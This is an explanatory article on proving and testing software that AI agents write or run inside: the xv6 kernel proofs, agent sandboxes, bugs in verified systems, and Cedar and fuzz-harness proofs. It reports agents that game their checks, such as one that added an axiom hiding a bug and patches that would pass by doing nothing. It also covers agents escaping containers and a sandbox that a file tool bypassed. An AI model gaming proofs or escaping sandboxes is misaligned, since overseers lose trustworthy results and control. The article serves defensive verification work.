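The official processor model also had a fault. RISC-V processors can update the table that lists a program's memory pages to record which ones the program has used. In the model, a core wrote the updated entry back without checking that it was still valid. If another core had just deleted the entry to take the page away from the program, the write restored the entry and the program's access. The researchers noticed when they couldn't complete a proof about these tables, and the model's maintainers agreed that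 the problem was real. If the model had been equally wrong in a way that made the proof easier, the proof would have succeeded.

To look for errors of that kind, they ran 77 short test programs on QEMU, on a real RISC-V board and on a simulated processor design, and checked whether the model could reproduce every result. The tests revealed 35 discrepancies. The model's disk carried out requests in the order it received them, while QEMU's could reorder them, so the researchers corrected the model and redid the disk driver's proofs. Their first memory model was also too orderly. Without these tests, the theorem would have described a machine on which cores always see each other's writes at once. Two of the remaining mismatches come from the official processor model. It fixes the size and layout of the cache that stores recently used page table entries, and QEMU's cache behaves differently.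 It also deliberately allows access only to the first core's timer and interrupt registers, so it can't reproduce the test results from the real board's other cores.

### What people still had to do

Claude Code wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant, over 102 days. Even if both researchers had worked every day, their work would total less than one person-year. They paid under $3,000 for subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. The agents ran for 2,153 hours in total and received 6,058 prompts from the researchers, with a median length of 13 words.

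| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code | 8,700 lines of C in 2009 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Origin | designed for proof | written for teaching |
| Cores | one | eight |
| Lines of proof and specification | 200,000 in 2009, 480,000 in 2014 | 1.6 million, a fifth of it generated by tools |
| Human effort | about 20 person-years for the first proof | two people over 102 days |
| Assembly and boot code | assumed | proved |
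| Every system call returns | proved | not proved |
| Noninterference | proved, without timing | not proved |

The effort figures don't isolate what AI contributed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich built on a logic for concurrent programs and a processor model that others had spent years developing, and they proved weaker security properties than the seL4 team eventually did. But they also handled problems that seL4's design avoids, such as several cores running kernel code at the same time. Still, these factors don't easily explain such a large difference in effort. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a similar experience with a compiler, in which an AI agent finished a 7,800-line proof in about four days, while a comparable proof had taken several months by hand.

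People still had to design the proof. The agents were good at proving a function correct once they had a clear specification, but poor at finding useful abstractions and at deciding which part of the kernel should own which data. Without guidance, they specified the file system in terms of individual disk blocks, and the specifications grew too long to work with. The researchers then made them reason about files and directories. On several tasks, an agent added lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers discarded the work and started over. While trying to prove a buggy function correct, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid the problem.

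Reading was the other human task, and the researchers missed a problem with one of their theorems. Near the end of the project, they asked an agent to confirm that all the work was complete. It replied that one part, the file system's safety after a crash, was not. The theorem was true, so Rocq had accepted its proof, but the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it did not cover the case it was meant for. An agent had recorded this in one of many bullet points in a design document, but neither researcher had read that far.

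Rocq checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to read its 1.6 million lines. A person still has to read the definitions that give the final theorem its meaning. The theorem about console behaviour depends on 4,627 lines of them, of which 1,591 describe the permitted output and nearly all the rest describe the memory and devices. The processor model adds about 21,000 lines. Even without that model, the definitions are about 70% as long as the kernel's source code, so for a kernel this small the proof hardly reduces the amount of text to review. But it does let the reviewer check statements such as what a disk does, which is easier than checking that eight cores never interfere with each other.

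### What agents run on

Few agents run on anything like seL4 or xv6. Coding agents need compilers, package managers and a full set of Linux commands, so in 2026 they usually run in Linux containers or small virtual machines. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod observe in *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) that developers are now using just the flawed mechanisms of earlier decades to try to enclose AI systems trained to find security flaws.

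A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes with a restricted view of the machine. All containers on a machine share its kernel. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, though any one machine uses only part of it. Developers review and fuzz that code continuously, but nobody has proved the kernel as a whole correct. An agent can escape its container if it finds one exploitable flaw in a system call it is allowed to make.

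A small virtual machine gives the agent its own copy of Linux, and an attacker who takes over that copy still has to get through the hypervisor. Firecracker, which AWS wrote to run such machines, works with KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that uses the processor's support for virtual machines. Firecracker's developers use the bounded model checker Kani on selected parts of their code, such as the component that limits a machine's disk and network traffic and the code that reads requests from its virtual devices. The results hold for those functions within the bounds and assumptions of each proof harness, and don't cover the rest of Firecracker or KVM. Firecracker is on Anthropic's list of projects with newly reported vulnerabilities.

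Researchers have gone further in verifying the hypervisor itself. Kaashoek and Zeldovich list SeKVM, a version of KVM for Arm processors with a verified core that runs on multiple CPUs. They also list an attempt, never completed, to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V.

AWS makes the most ambitious claim for a commercial service. In late 2025 it announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, which it describes as formally verified, for servers with its Graviton5 processors. This small component, separate from the rest of the hypervisor, enforces the boundaries between customers' virtual machines. The claim covers only that component on those servers. If a company rents one virtual machine and runs twenty agents inside it in containers, the engine protects the company from other AWS customers, but only the shared Linux kernel separates the agents from each other.

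According to Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, a proof about a Rust hypervisor holding an untrusted AI would require precise, tested definitions of the processor, Rust, the Rust compiler's intermediate language, and how the pieces of a program are linked and loaded, along with tools that relate each layer to the next. They note that comparable definitions have each taken a substantial group of researchers many years. The xv6 proof needed fewer definitions because it starts from the compiled instructions, but every recompilation changes the code that the proof is about.

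### When the code changes

A proof applies to one version of a program. For seL4, the cost of updating it depended less on the size of a change than on how many of the kernel's invariants the change disturbed:

- A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove.
- A new way of replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. It created and deleted capabilities at moments when earlier proofs had assumed that none would appear or vanish.
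- Interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces took 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify, about 32% of the effort up to that point.

Klein and colleagues kept the proofs up to date with the kernel for almost a decade. They think this would have been infeasible without a machine to recheck everything.

With xv6, even a trivial edit moves instructions to new addresses, and every proof that mentions an address has to change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved to a new version of the kernel 26 times and could measure the work for 25 of them. The median update took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts from a person. The quickest took 2 minutes. The slowest, in which the code gained a new check and its specification also had to change, took 12.2 hours. Together, the 25 updates took 1.8% of the agents' total running time. Correcting the processor model took 10.9 hours, longer than most kernel updates,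 partly because the new version brought other changes.

At that speed, proofs could plausibly keep up with a small kernel under active development, but Linux has a new release every two or three months, each with thousands of changes, and urgent security fixes in between. If a company running a verified kernel learns of a fault in something the proof assumed, such as the boot code or a device, it must either install the repair before anyone has redone the proof or leave a known hole open while it waits. A regression suite can run on the repaired version within minutes, so the company will probably install the repair and rely on tests until the proof is redone.

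## What has gone wrong in formally verified software?

A company that runs a verified kernel and discovers a fault in its boot code has not found a mistake in the proof. It has found that something the proof took for granted is false. Researchers have searched several verified programs for faults, and almost everything they found was of this sort. The payment gate could fail in six such ways:

| Where the fault lies | How the payment gate would fail |
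|---|---|
| Wrong specification | The theorem limits each session, but the company wanted a limit per day |
| Empty specification | The theorem's preconditions contradict each other, so it covers no request at all |
| Wrong model of the environment | The proof assumes that the bank receives each message once, but the network delivers one twice |
| Unverified code beside the verified part | The program that reads the request takes "1.000", a German way of writing a thousand, to mean 1 |
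| Checker, compiler or runtime | The compiler translates the comparison with 1,000 incorrectly |
| Deployed system differs from the proved one | The server still runs last month's version |

In every row, the checker has accepted the proof.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is the most systematic search of this kind. It examines IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Such software is hard to get right because messages can go missing and machines can crash at any moment. IronFleet's developers proved it correct in Dafny, and the other two teams used Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq.

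The researchers read the code and specifications, fed the systems damaged network traffic and file operations, and checked whether a bug in one system also existed in the others. They spent more than eight months looking specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree. They found none. They did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

- 11 were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.
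- 3 were in the verification tools.
- 2 were in the specifications.

Developers had confirmed or fixed nearly all of the bugs by the time Fonseca and colleagues published their study. The faulty components were typically a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the danger lies where verified and unverified code meet, not in the operating system or the rest of the trusted base. That result is partly due to the study's design, which excluded bugs in the operating system, the core verifier and the hardware.

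The absence of protocol bugs is more impressive, because many of the known bugs that the same researchers examined in mature distributed systems without proofs were in the protocols. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that the comparison should be with systems checked by other techniques. He thought the useful question was which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The researchers' study has no data on that, so it supports the claim that proof removed a difficult class of bugs but can't show that proof was the most efficient way to do so.

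### Specifications that are wrong or empty

One of the two specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification didn't guarantee that the system carries out each request exactly once. If the network duplicated a client's packet, the system could act on it twice and still satisfy its theorem. A payment service with this bug could pay a supplier's invoice twice. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of teaching notes on the research, points out that a specification may promise too little or too much.

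Testers can catch a weak specification by writing down a behaviour it should forbid, such as one request followed by two payments, and using the checker to see whether the specification allows it.

A theorem about data compression shows how easily a reader can overestimate a specification. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software, in Lean and proved properties of it. One of the main theorems covers any data *d* under a gigabyte and any compression level *ℓ*:

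decompress(compress(*d*, *ℓ*)) = *d*.

This is a strong promise, since no file will ever come back damaged. But two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, without compressing anything. Giving their output to a different zlib program would expose them immediately. The equation also covers only data that the matching compressor produced, whereas an attacker would send data that no working compressor would write. The lean-zip proofs also cover the compressed format and its checksum.

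A proof checker cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its writer intended. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, an account by the company Succinct of proving cryptographic results, reports that most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which needed careful review over dozens of iterations. A theorem of a few lines is easy to review, but a full cryptographic protocol can require auditing a thousand lines of Lean.

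An empty specification is harder to notice because nothing in it looks wrong. Suppose one precondition of the gate's theorem requires amounts to be positive, and another, left over from a draft that recorded payments as negative numbers, requires them to be negative. No request satisfies both, so the theorem is true of every gate, including one that approves every request. The xv6 theorem that assumed a fresh disk after every crash was a milder case of this problem. In Chapar, a faulty test case voided the guarantee that the system was meant to give client programs.

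An engineer can expose the contradiction by using the checker to test whether one ordinary request, such as 400 on a total of 0, meets all the preconditions. Moon and Varshney's mutation check would also expose it, because the proof would still succeed after somebody broke the gate.

### Surroundings that behave differently from the model

Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but the program sent its updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. Before applying an update, a server checked that every earlier update it depended on had arrived, but an old update that arrived again would also pass this check.

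Fonseca and colleagues turned this into a test with three clients. Client A sets a key to "NA" and then to "Request". Client B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" under another key. Then a duplicate of A's first message arrives, and the server sets the first key back to "NA". Client C now sees the reply but not the request. Chapar had a machine-checked proof that this could not happen. If a packet was lost, clients of the server that missed it would also never see the update and might not see later ones.

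A test program that drops, repeats and delays packets between the machines finds both faults quickly. The tester only has to doubt the assumption, without suspecting a particular line of code.

A programming language is also part of the environment, and its rules can differ from what the author of a proof expects. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a bug found by the developers of Google's Native Client, a sandbox for untrusted programs. After a cleanup, a piece of C code shifted the number 1 left by 32 places on a machine with 32-bit integers. The C standard leaves that operation undefined, so a compiler may do anything with it, and this one turned a safety check in the sandbox into an instruction that does nothing.

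The compiler had followed the standard. A proof that treated the shift as ordinary arithmetic would have succeeded, as the proof with unlimited integers did for the flawed payment gate. A negative test, which attempts a forbidden action and expects a refusal, would have failed on the compiled sandbox as soon as the check disappeared, if it exercised that check.

### Unverified code beside the proof

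Most of the bugs in the 2017 study were mundane. Verdi's server, for example, received requests over TCP, which delivers a stream of bytes that may arrive in pieces. The unverified code assumed that one call to the operating system would return a whole request. When a call returned only part of a request, the code tried to interpret that part and crashed.

Another Verdi bug let a client inject commands. The server exchanged requests as lines of text but didn't check for line breaks inside a key, so a client could ask for a key whose name contained a line break followed by a second, complete request. The server carried out both, and from then on it answered each request with the reply to the previous one, so a client asking for one key could receive the value of another.

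The equivalent fault would be serious in control software, which constantly turns a model's text into structured requests. If the code that passes allowed payments to the bank had this fault, a line break in a payee's name could let through a second payment that the gate never checked, even though the proof about the gate would still be valid.

Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that skips the verified parts and mainly tests the interfaces. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it after finding those bugs, so the result shows that such tests can be automated but gives little evidence of how many unknown bugs the toolkit would find elsewhere.

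*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar search of lean-zip in April 2026, with a much larger budget of test runs. A Claude agent received the code without its theorems, its documentation or the links to the older C version. The agent wasn't told about the proofs because it might have given up early if it had known of them. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the program, together with tools that detect memory errors and undefined behaviour. It also wrote 48 malicious files itself, modelled on known attacks against zlib.

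After 105,823,818 runs, the tools had reported no memory error in the code generated from lean-zip's own Lean source. They found two faults elsewhere, one in Lean's runtime and one in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives.

The archive reader in lean-zip takes the size of each compressed file from the archive's header and tries to allocate that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the archive. A 156-byte ZIP file whose header gives a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary unzip program checks the stated size and handles such a file. Nobody had proved any theorem about lean-zip's archive reader, so no proof failed here, although people described the package as verified.

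Some of the credit for the clean result probably belongs to the Lean language rather than the proofs, because Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it. The archive reader had no theorems proved about it and also had no memory error of its own. The tools checked for crashes and memory faults, so the 105 million runs are weaker evidence about whether the decompressed data was right, which is what the proofs are about.

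### Checkers, compilers and runtimes

The other fault was in the runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory, calculated as a 64-bit number. When *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only about 23 bytes, and the program then tries to read up to *n* bytes into them. This is the same error as in the payment gate, with larger integers, but it occurs in software that the proofs assume to be correct. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a repair was pending when the post appeared.

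The attack reached the runtime through the archive reader, which passed on the size given in the header without checking it. Comparing that size with the length of the file would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip, but other Lean programs would still have used the faulty runtime.

Verification tools can also wrongly report success. Fonseca and colleagues found two ways to make IronFleet's verification framework accept incorrect programs. One involved incompatible software libraries, and the other involved a signal, a short message the operating system uses to interrupt a program. They recommend that verifiers fail safely. Microsoft's conformance tests apply the same rule to a policy engine. A verifier can be tested for this by submitting a program with a known error, interrupting the tool at various moments, and checking that it never reports success.

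An AI agent that writes proofs has a motive to look for such weaknesses, because it can finish its task with a false "verified" result. *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents that produce verified software, guards against this in Lean. Its checker copies only the parts the agent was allowed to write into a clean file, rechecks every step with Lean's small core checker, and compares the theorem with an untouched copy. It also rejects any proof that uses axioms beyond three standard ones. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, doesn't produce a proof that another program could recheck, so the benchmark can only search the text for forbidden shortcuts and then trust Verus's result. *LeanParanoia*, a separate tool that looks for tricks in Lean proofs, comes with a warning that it can't guarantee complete soundness.

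The strongest evidence about compilers comes from Yang's team, who wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. The testers compile each one with several compilers, run the results and compare the outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote suggests which. The testers don't need to know the correct output in advance, but each program must have exactly one correct meaning, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined and another 52 that it leaves open.

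Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another, and some of these compilers were routinely used for safety-critical equipment. In one version of GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, a function that checked whether 1 is greater than 255 returned true when the two numbers had different one-byte types. A payment gate depends on this sort of comparison. Yang's team concluded that fixed test suites, which compiler developers mostly rely on, are inadequate for quality control.

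One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers have proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all of them in parts outside the proof. By the time they finished the paper, the researchers could find no code-generation bug in the newest version. That record is much better than the other compilers' records, but the random programs didn't use strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory, and the vote among the compilers would miss an error they all shared.

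An engineer can run the compiled payment gate on the boundary cases, which would catch a comparison translated as badly as the one GCC got wrong. A proof about the compiled instructions, like the ones for seL4 and xv6, removes the need to trust the compiler.

### When the running system is a different one

Hickey found two gaps between the protection his benchmark claimed and the protection it had. In one, a comment at the top of the program that ran the Verus checker said it worked inside a sandbox, but Hickey searched the file and found no code that implemented one. The checker had been running unconfined on files written by AI agents.

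The other gap was in the sandbox around the agents. It restricted shell commands and everything they started, but the agents' tool for reading files ran outside it. Hickey's safety test missed this because it tried to read forbidden files only through the shell, where the sandbox blocked it. In 278 recorded runs on Lean tasks, Hickey found no case in which an agent had pointed its file tool at a forbidden path, so the gap seems to have done no harm there. Testers should attempt the forbidden read through each tool that the agent has.

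Anthropic's FlashProve, published on 2 November 2026, has a subtler version of the same problem. It lets a customer check which model wrote a reply. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then attaches a cryptographic proof to each reply. A verifier program checks the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the weights. Control software could use this to check that the model sending requests is the one an evaluator approved.

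The cryptographic proof accompanies a single reply. A separate mathematical proof in Lean covers the method and establishes, among other things, that the verifier accepts only true claims. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes three versions of the system: the paper, the protocol in Lean, and the code that runs. Anthropic doesn't promise that the three match, and someone has to go through the Lean statements by hand to check.

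The repository contains a slow verifier written in Lean, which the theorem covers, and a fast one in C++ for daily use, which it doesn't. The two agreed on every test proof. Comparing them is the right kind of test for this gap, but an attacker needs only one forged proof that the C++ verifier accepts and the Lean verifier would reject, so forgeries of many kinds are more useful test cases than valid proofs. *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system, notes that FlashProve's GPU programs are also tested but not proved correct. These programs are part of the prover, which the provider runs. A fault in them could leak the weights or spoil a valid proof, but it shouldn't make a false claim pass, because the method already assumes that the provider may cheat.

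The model in the proof also differs from the model that companies actually serve. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and picks each next word deterministically. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, and choose words partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the choices of the whole-number version, and that none matched at every position. An honest provider could therefore fail the check unless it serves the whole-number version.

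Song (2026), an independent researcher, makes this the main objection to such systems in *FlashProve-Next*, writing that "the surrogate is not what runs". Song proposes a rival that checks random samples of the ordinary floating-point calculation and tolerates rounding. It supports a weaker claim, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the committed computation on every reply and still pass. Song also labels each technical claim in the paper as proved in Lean, proved on paper, assumed, measured, estimated or open, so readers can see what the proof covers.

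### The dispute over what a proof can be about

Philosophical objections to program proofs predate all of these cases. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, apply it to other problems and find the mistakes, not because somebody has written out a proof. In their view, proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this, so they can't earn the same trust. They added that the step from an informal requirement to a formal specification must be informal.

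Dijkstra called an earlier version of the paper a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. Proof assistants later provided a better answer in practice, because they check every step with a small core program that thousands of people use and try to break. The objection still applies to the statements being proved, though, as it did to the xv6 crash theorem.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, raised a different problem, that deduction cannot guarantee what a physical computer will do. A proof can establish what follows from axioms, and an abstract machine does whatever its axioms require, but a real computer's behavior depends on physical causes. A proof about a running program therefore holds only relative to assumptions about the machine, and only observation can support those assumptions.

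Ten computer scientists replied with an angry letter to the journal, complaining that Fetzer had misrepresented the field, whose practitioners did not claim to prove facts about physical machines. The logician Jon Barwise responded more calmly in 1989, observing that all applied mathematics works with models and that people go wrong when they confuse the model with the thing. Engineers still calculate the load on a bridge, even though the calculation assumes an idealised beam.

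Fetzer was right about the logic, and the failures in this section support him, since the network, the runtime and the served model all differed from the ones in the proofs. But his argument gives no reason to prefer testing, which also relies on assumptions. Forty years after the 1979 paper, Lipton's own blog discussed the CompCert results in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), under the heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen".

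A proof also changes which facts people must establish by observation. Without one, the company must learn whether its gate ever overspends from its own agents' use of it. With a proof about the compiled code, the company must instead find out whether the processor follows its published description. Everyone who uses that processor is also testing this, and the manufacturer has strong reasons to test it too.

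## How are tests and proofs combined?

After a proof is finished, someone still has to check, usually by testing, whether the model matches the code and whether the machine behaves as the proof assumes. Some teams now decide from the start which questions to settle by proof and which by testing.

### A proved model beside a tested program

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for authorisation policies. A program describes a request (who wants to do what, to which resource), and Cedar returns "allow" or "deny". Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

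AWS engineers wrote Cedar twice. The first version is a short, executable model in Lean, and they proved theorems about it, including the two rules above. Cedar's validator checks a policy before anyone uses it, and another theorem shows that evaluating a policy the validator accepts can't fail with a type error, such as an attempt to add a name to a number. The second version is the Rust program that customers run, and the theorems don't cover it.

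The engineers connect the Lean model to the program by differential random testing. A generator produces policies, data and requests, both versions process them, and any difference between the answers means that one version is wrong. The Lean model leaves out some parts of the program, such as the code that reads a policy from text. The engineers check those parts with property-based tests. One test checks that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy.

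*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that proofs uncovered 4 bugs, all in the validator, and that random tests uncovered 21 more in various parts of the system. The two methods find different mistakes, so these counts don't show which is better. If the rule behind the validator is wrong, the Lean and Rust versions can share the mistake, and tests that compare them won't find it, but an attempt to prove the rule correct will fail. The proofs cover only the Lean version, so the tests have to catch mistakes in the Rust code.

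There are two ways to avoid relying on tests to link the model to the Rust code. One is a refinement proof of the kind done for seL4, but this takes far more work and must be updated whenever the code is optimized. The other is to generate the production code from the model, which leaves no second version to compare, but generated code tends to be slower and harder for ordinary engineers to maintain. AWS wanted fast, conventional Rust, so it can rely on the theorems for the Rust program only as far as the tests show that the program agrees with the model.

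Suppose the company proves that a Lean model with unlimited whole numbers enforces the payment cap, then tests the flawed 32-bit gate against the model. The model is an excellent test oracle, and one suitable input will expose the fault. But even with 1,000 already spent, a test of a million random amounts has a 63% chance of missing the fault.

### Cedar in front of agents

In December 2025 AWS announced that customers could use Cedar to control AI agents. Its AgentCore service puts a gateway between an agent and its tools, and the gateway checks each tool call against the customer's Cedar policies before the tool runs. Customers can also describe a rule in ordinary English and have a language model draft the policy. Automated reasoning then checks whether the draft permits too much or can never apply.

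Cedar's proofs concern how it applies a policy, so a bad policy remains the customer's problem. Here are two ways of writing the payment cap:

```
// Version A
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount > 0 && context.total + context.amount <= 1000 };

// Version B
permit (principal, action, resource);
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount <= 0 || context.total + context.amount > 1000 };
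```

The two versions give the same answer for ordinary payments. Cedar uses 64-bit integers, and if a sum doesn't fit, it reports an error and ignores the policy in which the error occurred. If 1,000 has already been spent, a request for 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 causes this error. In version A, Cedar ignores the permit and so denies the payment. In version B, it ignores the forbid, and the general permit still applies, so it allows the payment.

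Differential testing won't flag this, because AWS designed Cedar to behave this way and the Lean model and the Rust program agree. A solver that compares the two versions would find the request, and so would a boundary test with the largest possible number. Cedar also stores nothing between requests, so the surrounding program has to store the running total and supply it as `context.total`. That program needs its own tests or proof.

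### Fuzz tests as specifications

Most open-source projects lack the specialists needed to write a model like Cedar's, but many have fuzz tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude used such tests to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

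The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software continuously. Each project supplies fuzz harnesses, short functions that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library, for instance by asking a JSON library to parse it. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, call the Anthropic project OSS-Verify and explain how it turns a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. It also inserts sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program on an invalid memory access or an undefined operation.
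2. A tool combines the program's machine code with formal descriptions of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the statement that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of this statement by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, which accepts or rejects it.
4. If a real bug blocks the proof, Claude patches the library. The tool then generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

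The last step is easy to cheat on, because a library patched to do nothing would never crash. The team therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch.

The proof shows that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program terminates normally, without a memory-safety violation or a failed assertion, under every memory layout and every response that the modelled operating system can give. Some harnesses check more than crashes. If a harness compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original, the proof also shows that decompression recovers the input.

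The proofs cover inputs up to 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 of these, so no fuzzer will ever test a noticeable share of them. But a proof with this limit would miss the wrapped counter in wolfSSL, which needed a message of over four gigabytes. The team can raise the limit if it redoes the proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the model covers only single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget. Most people run these libraries on other processors, in builds the proofs don't cover.

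Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points, one for each harness, and found hundreds of bugs on the way. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists some that had escaped testing for years:

- a counter in a decompression routine that could underflow and cause a write outside the permitted memory
- a fault in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory
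- an out-of-bounds read that depends on the order of operations on file descriptors
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser
- a logic error that defeated a limit on loading files.

A fuzzer could in principle have found the image decoder fault, but fuzzers, unlike attempted proofs, favour small inputs because these run faster.

The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, more than all of seL4's proofs and specifications in 2014. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total in its title. People don't have to read the proofs, but it costs money to have a model write them and computers check them. Lim and colleagues list the cost of generating proofs among the things the approach still has to reduce, and Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of proofs to lower it. Outsiders can check only some of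 the results. Proofs for 32 of the libraries were public when Lim's team wrote. Anthropic is publishing proofs for targets that needed no code changes, along with the specifications for targets it could not prove.

Such a proof about the library that parses the payment gate's requests would show that an agent can't use a malformed request to overwrite the gate's total in memory, at least on the modelled machine. The no-crash property doesn't cover whether the gate makes the right decision on a well-formed request.

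### What a fuzz harness leaves out

OSS-Verify needs no new specification because it uses the fuzz harness as one. Lim and colleagues object that nobody wrote these harnesses to be specifications. A fuzz harness is meant to feed random bytes to a library quickly, so it typically makes one fixed sequence of calls. A proof about the harness covers only programs that use the library in the same way.

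Their example is a small invented library that reads data in pieces. A program opens a stream, reads from it any number of times, and closes it. The read function should limit each request to the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly limits each request to the length of the whole stream. The fuzz harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. The proof succeeds because the two limits are equal on the first read. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream will read 16 bytes past the end.

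The flawed payment gate would pass in the same way. If a harness starts a session, sends one payment and stops, the total is always zero when the payment arrives, so no single amount can make the sum wrap around. A valid proof could establish that the gate never overspends in such sessions, even though an agent could empty the account with two requests.

Lim's team propose replacing fuzz harnesses with verification harnesses, which can make every legal sequence of calls. Their harness reads its input two bytes at a time. The first byte selects an operation (open, read or close), and the second supplies an argument, such as the number of bytes to read. The harness skips any operation that the library's rules forbid at that point, such as a read before the first open. Otherwise, the proof would fail because of misuse rather than a bug in the library. With this restriction, every input corresponds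 to a program that follows the rules, so a proof about all inputs covers all such programs.

AI agents extract the rules from the code and the documentation. One agent writes the harness, and another writes the rules about the order of operations as formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "no read occurs after a close until the next open". A language model assesses the formulas, and the workflow checks that the harness and the formulas agree. The researchers then review each harness by hand.

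They built harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries with public proofs, and counted how many of each library's functions the two kinds of harness call:

| Library | What it does | Fuzz harness | Verification harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| cJSON | reads and writes JSON | 6.5% | 100% |
| zlib | compresses data | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| zstd | compresses data | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| libpcap | captures network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
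| cgif | writes GIF images | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 29 | | 22.1% | 89.3% |

For 15 of the 29 libraries, the fuzz harness calls less than a tenth of the functions. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because one function can run a great deal of internal code. The harness for cJSON calls only 6.5% of its functions, but those may well include the parser, which receives hostile input. The figures also understate the gap, as Lim's team points out, because a harness that calls every function may still do so in one fixed order. The order of calls matters less when an attacker controls only the data, since the client program sets the order. It matters more for a gate or proxy that runs for weeks, keeps a library's state between requests, and lets the agent's requests determine what it does next.

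Nobody has yet proved any of these 29 harnesses. A proof would have to cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls, so it needs an invariant, as the proof of the payment gate does. For the invented library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the stream. Real libraries need invariants about linked structures in memory, and the prover has to prove them for machine code. The researchers released the harnesses as challenges for others. In the meantime, the harnesses work as fuzz tests, and the researchers found new bugs when they used them that way.

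The guarantee would also hold only for well-behaved programs, so code that an agent writes itself would still need a sandbox.

### When people keep control of the specification

In two smaller projects, both reported in 2026, people set the specifications. The first concerns liblzma, the compression library used by xz-utils, a set of tools found on many Linux machines. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, proved that functions in liblzma's decoder are memory-safe and that each function, if it returns, computes what a model requires.

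People wrote and reviewed the models and the contracts, which fix what each function may assume and must guarantee. Agents wrote the proofs but could not change the contracts. If an agent found a goal unprovable, it had to stop, propose an exact change and explain why the change was unavoidable. A person then decided whether to accept it. The axiom added in the xv6 project shows the risk that this rule addresses.

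The proofs took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. The paper gives the number of finished functions as 22 in its introduction and 27 in its abstract. The largest function has 338 lines of C, and its proof has 183,268 lines. The work showed that when the decoder receives no input, the code adds zero to a null pointer and subtracts one null pointer from another, which is undefined behaviour. A different kind of undefined behaviour had disabled the safety check in Native Client's sandbox.

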